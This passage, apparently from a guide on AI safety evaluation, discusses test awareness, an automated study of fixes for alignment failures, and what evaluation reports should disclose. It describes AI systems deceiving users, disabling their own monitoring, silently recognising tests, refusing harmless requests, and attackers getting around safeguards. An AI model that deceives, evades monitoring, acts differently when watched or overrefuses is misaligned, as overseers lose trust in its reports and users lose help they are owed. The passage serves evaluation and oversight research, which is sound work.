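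A team can partly separate the effect of test awareness from the effect of the scenario by adding a note to the old and new scenarios saying they are tests. If the failure rates still differ, awareness probably isn't the main cause, because the model was told about the test in both. This doesn't work if the note suppresses nearly all failures, and the team still needs to run both scenarios without the note to measure how the model ordinarily behaves.

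### When an evaluation chooses the fix

Developers also use evaluations to choose between ways of fixing a model. The chosen fix may move the failure into behaviour that the evaluation doesn't test, or it may stop the model from helping with violent plans by making it refuse harmless requests too.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, had AI agents search for such fixes. The ten target failures included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. A separate evaluator scored every attempt on three to five benchmarks:

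share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The agents therefore couldn't score well with a method that improved results on one benchmark but worsened them on another.

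The study also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The methods selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and did better than the untrained models in almost all of the Petri audits. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

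An experiment with fewer benchmarks shows why the wider set was necessary. When agents working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) saw their score on only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Single jailbreak benchmarks also rewarded refusal. On HarmBench, the methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

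### What the capability checks missed

To pass, a method also had to avoid significantly reducing general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following. All ten selected methods passed, yet instruction-following got worse in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The check rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 prompts, that requires a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points. An ordinary test of the difference between two scores would require a fall of only about 8 or 9 points (11 to 13 divided by √2), because independent errors partly cancel out. It would probably have flagged all five methods. A paired test on the same prompts could be even more sensitive.

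The ten results together are more convincing than any one alone. If training had no effect on instruction-following and the results were independent, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. They aren't fully independent, since the ten experiments used five original models and the same prompts, but a small general loss is much more likely than ten unlucky measurements. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

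### Ten failures at once

In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues scored each method only on the failure it was meant to fix. They acknowledge that another failure could emerge unnoticed, so they ran two larger searches, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. In each search, Petri scored ten safety problems together, though not exactly the same ten. Methods also had to pass checks for excessive refusal, incoherence, stated awareness of being tested, and significant deterioration on any of the ten problems.

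There was little sign of failures moving among the ten scores. In the search on the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten, and only two made any score significantly worse. Refusal was a much bigger problem, with 69 of the 73 rejected attempts failing the refusal check.

The highest-scoring attempt failed the refusal check. It scored 48.0, more than twice the 21.6 scored by the best attempt that passed, and did better on nine of the ten safety problems.

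Even the winner may have moved slightly in that direction. Its refusal score was 1.047 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 1.011 for the untrained model, and the lower end of its confidence interval was right at the limit. A search that keeps the highest score among hundreds of attempts will tend to select one that only just passes. The difference is tiny, but the refusal scores came from the same adversarial conversations as the safety scores, and those conversations may contain few of the harmless requests ordinary users make.

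The checks exclude some forms of relocation and leave others open:

| Check | What it can exclude | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld benchmark | A fix that works only on the benchmarks used to choose it | A move to a different form of the same failure |
| Capability tests | A collapse in the tested abilities | Smaller losses, or losses in other abilities |
| Refusal check | A clear rise in refusals within the audit | Refusals of kinds of requests that the audit lacks |
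| Joint scoring of ten problems | Large trades among the ten | A move to an eleventh problem |
| Test-awareness check | A model that behaves well and openly states that it is in a test | A model that recognises the test silently |
| Larger models | A fix that works only on the original model | Side effects that nobody measures at either size |

The first row's limitation arises because Chen and colleagues required each withheld benchmark to test the same mechanism as the visible ones. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction, for example, are different problems, and a fix for one may do nothing for the other. The requirement is fair for testing whether a fix generalises, but the results can't show whether the model now lies in other situations.

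Some of the remaining gaps would take little work to close. The study already has benchmarks for ten failures, so a team could also test each model on the nine failures it was not trained against. The team could also write a few scenarios about behaviour that none of the benchmarks cover and keep them out of the search until the end. Failures that appear only after further training need a later test, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

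## What a report should disclose

Most people who rely on an evaluation never see its ledger or its transcripts. They can check a claim of improvement only if the published report gives them enough figures to redo the arithmetic. For a pipeline with several stages, those are:

- what counts as a case and as a failure, because a switch from counting runs to counting actions can raise the total without finding anything new
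- how many cases the team planned, and how many entered and left each stage, because failures can disappear along with missing cases
- discards, errors and unreadable verdicts, with reasons, because leaving them out changes every rate
- the retry policy, with first and final results, because rechecking only one kind of verdict pushes the count in one direction
- the overlap between stages, because two stages may each take credit for the same catch
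- the reference check, including how the team chose the cases for it, because reviewers who read only flagged runs can't measure misses
- the final detection and false-alarm rates, with intervals, because one stage's figures can improve while the pipeline's don't
- the failures that the old pipeline caught and the new one misses, because a small net gain can conceal serious losses
- everything that changed between versions, because a new cut-off or a bigger budget may explain a gain that the team credits to a new stage.

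*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends also disclosing the evaluator's relationship with the developer of the tested model. A comparison of pipelines should also name whoever built the new stage, especially if the same people reviewed the disputed runs.

### One page for the running example

Below is a one-page report for the invented running example. It adds a made-up definition of a failure and made-up details about retries and reviewers. The team doesn't know that there are exactly 100 true failures, so it works from the sample described in "Estimating what the pipeline missed".

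| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | On the same 1,000 runs, the new pipeline caught 65 confirmed failures and the old one caught 60. False alarms fell from 18 to 13. Either difference could be chance. |
| Case and failure | A case is one run on one scenario. A failure is a run in which the model deceived its user or disabled its own monitoring. |
| Flow | Planned: 1,000 runs. First judge: 1,000 in, 78 flagged, 922 passed. Follow-up stage: 922 in, 65 flagged, 857 passed. Confirmation stage: 143 in, 78 flags kept, 65 dropped. |
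| Discards and errors | No crashes, exclusions or unreadable verdicts. |
| Retries | None, so first and final results are the same. |
| Overlap | The follow-up stage sees only runs that the first judge passed, so the two can't flag the same run. |
| Reference check | Two people, working without the verdicts, read all 143 flagged runs and a random 200 of the other 857. They found 80 failures in the first group and 5 in the second, which implies about 101 in total. |
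| Detection rate | Old: 60 of about 101, or 59% (47% to 67%). New: 65 of about 101, or 64% (50% to 73%). These ranges cover only the luck of which 200 runs the reviewers read. |
| False-alarm rate | Old: 18 of about 899, or 2.0% (1.3% to 3.1%). New: 13 of about 899, or 1.4% (0.8% to 2.5%). |
| Gains and losses | Failures: 15 gained, 10 lost (*p* = 0.42; change in detection rate −5 to +15 points). False alarms: 14 removed, 9 added (*p* = 0.40). |
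| Changes | The team added the follow-up and confirmation stages and left the first judge, its prompt and its cut-off alone. Judgements rose from 1,000 to 2,065. |

The team's original headline was that its evaluation now catches 83% more failures. That figure compared the old pipeline's final list of 78 runs with the 143 runs that had a flag midway through the new pipeline, and 63 of those 143 were clean. Confirmed catches rose by only 8%, from 60 to 65, and that increase could be due to chance. The result counts as "unresolved" under the decision table in "Comparing the old pipeline with the new one".

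A report should give an interval for the change in the detection rate, because readers can't work it out from the intervals for the two rates. ISED describes two models that score 83 and 87 on a 100-question test, and cautions that overlapping intervals may leave no reason to think either is better. That caution is right for 100 questions, but on a test of 1,000 questions, the same percentages would have intervals of 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%. These still overlap, yet two equally good models would differ by at least that much only about 1% of the time. If the report also gives the number of cases gained and lost, readers can run the paired test themselves.

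### What the FDA asks of diagnostic tests

The FDA's 2007 guidance is advisory and covers medical tests, but it includes more of these items than the newer guidance on AI. It recommends that manufacturers report how many people they planned to test, how many they tested, how many they included in the final analysis and how many they left out. The planned number is easy to overlook. If a team planned 1,200 runs and reports 1,000, readers should ask about the other 200.

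The FDA also wants each rate reported as a fraction and a percentage, such as 490/500 and 98.0%, with a 95% confidence interval. It warns manufacturers not to discard unclear results. One option it suggests is to calculate the rates twice, counting unclear results as positive the first time and negative the second.

Suppose that in the running example the new pipeline returns unreadable verdicts on 10 of the 35 failures it misses and on 40 clean runs:

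| Treatment of unreadable verdicts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as flags | 75/100 (75%) | 53/900 (5.9%) |
| Count as passes | 65/100 (65%) | 13/900 (1.4%) |
| Leave out | 65/90 (72%) | 13/860 (1.5%) |

Leaving out the unreadable cases makes the pipeline look good on both measures at once, which the team could not achieve by either flagging all of them or passing all of them. Publishing the first two rows shows readers the choice the team faces.

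The FDA reserves the word "sensitivity" for comparisons with a reference standard. If a manufacturer has compared its test only with another imperfect test, it should report "positive percent agreement", since two tests can agree and both be wrong. An evaluation team that has compared its pipeline only with a second AI judge should likewise report agreement instead of a detection rate.

The guidance has little to offer on retries, because it assumes that each patient provides only one sample.

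### Newer guidance on AI evaluations

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice agreed by nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs of the tested model and any AI judge, along with the model version, code version and settings. They should record each change to the evaluation, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also validate AI judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

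The document mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, adversarial testing of safeguards, and the interpretation of results. Most tests for deception or sabotage therefore fall outside its scope, though its advice on logs and judges applies equally to them.

None of the three documents recommends everything on the list:

| Item | FDA | Network | ISED |
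|---|---|---|---|
| Case and failure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts at each stage | For the whole study only | No | No |
| Discards, errors and unclear results | Yes | Partly, through full logs | No |
| Retry policy, first and final results | No | Number of trials and how they combine | Whether the test reflects one trial or many |
| Overlap between stages | No | Agreement between judges, as an option | No |
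| Reference check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final error rates with intervals | Yes | Intervals for scores | Intervals for scores |
| Losses beside gains | Both error rates, but not the cases lost | No | No |
| Changes between versions | No | Yes | Only the version and settings tested |

Most of the gaps are in the rows that matter only when a pipeline has several stages or an earlier version. A team could follow all three documents without disclosing that its confirmation stage had thrown out 15 true failures.

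In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2) and invited comments until the end of March. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), it recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to measure. In August, NIST released another draft for evaluators, NIST AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026).

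Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a recommendation to consider publishing item-level results as well as totals, which could help fill the gaps in the table. If a team publishes the final verdict and reference result for every run, under the same identifiers for both pipelines, anyone can count the failures gained and lost. Final verdicts alone wouldn't show which stage lost a failure, so each stage needs its own column.

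The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton researchers strongly support it. They had an AI auditor read the transcripts of agents handling customer-service requests, and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation. Final accuracy scores would not have shown this. They also want evaluators to report how severe failures are, because a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted database can count equally in an average. The ten lost catches in the running example may also differ in severity, so the report should at least describe the worst of them.

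An interval also depends on the statistical method behind it. In work on 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST found that a more elaborate statistical model often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A report should therefore state the method used to calculate its interval along with the interval itself.

### Flow diagrams and scorecards

STARD is a reporting standard that medical journals use for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its 2015 version combines a checklist with a recommended flow diagram. *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer* describes the standard as covering the definitions of the new test and the reference test, their timing, and the flow of patients through the study. A case ledger contains the numbers for such a diagram. For the running example, the diagram would have a box for each stage, with 1,000 runs at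 the top and the three exits (78 kept, 65 dropped, 857 never flagged) at the bottom.

Timing matters in medicine because a patient's condition can change between the two tests. In an evaluation, the transcripts don't change, but the reviewers' definition of a failure can, so the report should state which version of the scoring guide they used.

*Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the protocol for an AI extension called STARD-AI, argues that much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had been published without AI-specific reporting guidance, which made it hard for readers to judge the quality of studies or compare their results.

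*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for the sections of developers' model reports that cover dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow.

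Grades make reports easy to compare, but a total can hide an important omission. A report graded in the same way on the nine items above could score 8 out of 9 while leaving out every failure that the new pipeline had lost. Readers should check which item scored zero before they look at the total.

### Before and after safety measures

A report also has to state which version of the model it tested. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test dangerous capabilities before and after adding safeguards, and publish both sets of results. The first test shows what someone could obtain by getting around the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work.

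A developer that publishes only how often its models give correct, dangerous answers can make two models look equally safe when one would be much more dangerous if its refusals failed. Suppose model A can answer 70% of a set of dangerous requests correctly but complies with only 10%, while model B can answer 10% and complies with 70%. If ability and compliance are independent, both give a correct, dangerous answer 7% of the time. If an attacker finds a way to make both comply with every request, A's rate rises to 70% and B's to 10%.

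Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found a similar contrast between two real models that are now old, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Both answered 70% to 75% of questions correctly on a test of potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with less than 15%. The researchers had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They stress that the case study isn't a formal safety evaluation.

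Their review of what developers had published on models of that period found large differences. OpenAI reported results for o1 both before and after safety measures. Anthropic reported the capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term or testing the safeguards. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with its safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1. These findings don't describe current practice, but the missing definition still matters because "before safety measures" could mean before a filter, before refusal training or before both, and each can give a different result.

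When a team compares two pipelines, the number of failures may fall because the developer added a filter between the two evaluations, even if the underlying model hasn't changed. The report should then give results with the filter on and off, and describe how the pipeline records a blocked answer.

Even careful publications leave items out. Anthropic's release of Petri 2.0 disclosed a likely drawback of its realism changes but not how it grouped related scores, so readers can't tell whether its intervals are wide enough. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified explained how it chose its problems but didn't include a sample of the rest, so readers can't estimate how many wrong solutions pass the tests.

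### When disclosure gives too much away

Publishing the scenarios can ruin a test, since developers may train later models on them. Publishing successful attacks can help people misuse the models. ISED considers both good reasons to withhold material, but adds that withholding only a small part of a test set may achieve little, because developers can use the published part to generate similar training data.

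Counts usually reveal much less. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with NIST's AI centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI). Scale keeps the test data private, but it has disclosed that experts wrote the 600 questions, which fields they cover, and that models are typically about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. A team could likewise publish almost everything in the one-page report above without revealing any scenarios.

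However, some counts are sensitive. If a report shows that a pipeline catches 90% of lies but only 10% of slow data theft, an attacker learns which to try. The prompt for an AI judge is another difficult case. ISED recommends making the prompt clear to readers, but the objection to publication holds here because a developer could train a model to satisfy a published prompt without improving its conduct.

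ISED suggests giving different audiences different levels of detail, which works for both cases. The public could get the overall rates and a description of the judge, while an outside evaluator could get the full logs, the prompt and the rates for each kind of failure. The evaluator would check that the ledger adds up, reread a random sample from each exit, and publish whether it got the same rates. The public would have to trust the evaluator instead of checking the results itself, so the report should disclose the evaluator's ties to the developer.

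### When a full review costs too much

Most of the list takes little work to report if the team has kept a ledger. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends saving each run's length, its prompt version and the reason it ended. With these records, software can count many of the exits. A common format could save further work. In another draft, NIST notes that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standard documentation to take less time and expertise to write and read.

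The reference check is the most time-consuming item. If a run takes 15 minutes to read, each reviewer needs about 86 hours for the 343 runs in the running example. Reading only the 48 runs on which the two pipelines' final verdicts differ would take 12 hours. The team could then report the gains and losses, but it should write "detection rate not measured" instead of calculating a rate from those 48 runs.

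When failures are very rare, even the full check may not help. If a model fails once in 10,000 runs, finding no failures in a random sample of 200 passed runs would rule out only a miss rate above about 1.9%, nearly 200 times the failure rate. A team that relies on planted failures instead should state that its detection rate applies only to planted failures.

The Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. When comparing pipelines, they should report exit counts first, because these take almost no extra resources to collect and reveal missing cases. They should then report the disagreements, followed by a random sample of the runs that neither pipeline flagged.

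### When readers misread small numbers

A team may worry that readers will draw bad conclusions from small counts if it publishes them. If a pipeline catches three of four planted failures, someone will report that it catches 75%, and then report a collapse if it catches two of the next four.

A report should give the counts behind a percentage, because 75% could come from four cases or 400. The FDA asks for the fraction and a confidence interval, which show the difference. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 95% for three of four cases, and from 71% to 79% for 300 of 400.

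Chance differences are a greater concern when a report divides its results into many groups. The FDA asks for results by test site and by relevant subgroup, and a safety evaluation might have 20 kinds of failure. If two pipelines are equally good and the team tests each kind separately at the usual 5% level, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one kind will show a significant difference by luck. That difference can then be presented as a serious loss by a critic or as a breakthrough by the team. The team should therefore name its main comparison before it sees the results, and publish counts for the other comparisons as differences to investigate with new runs.
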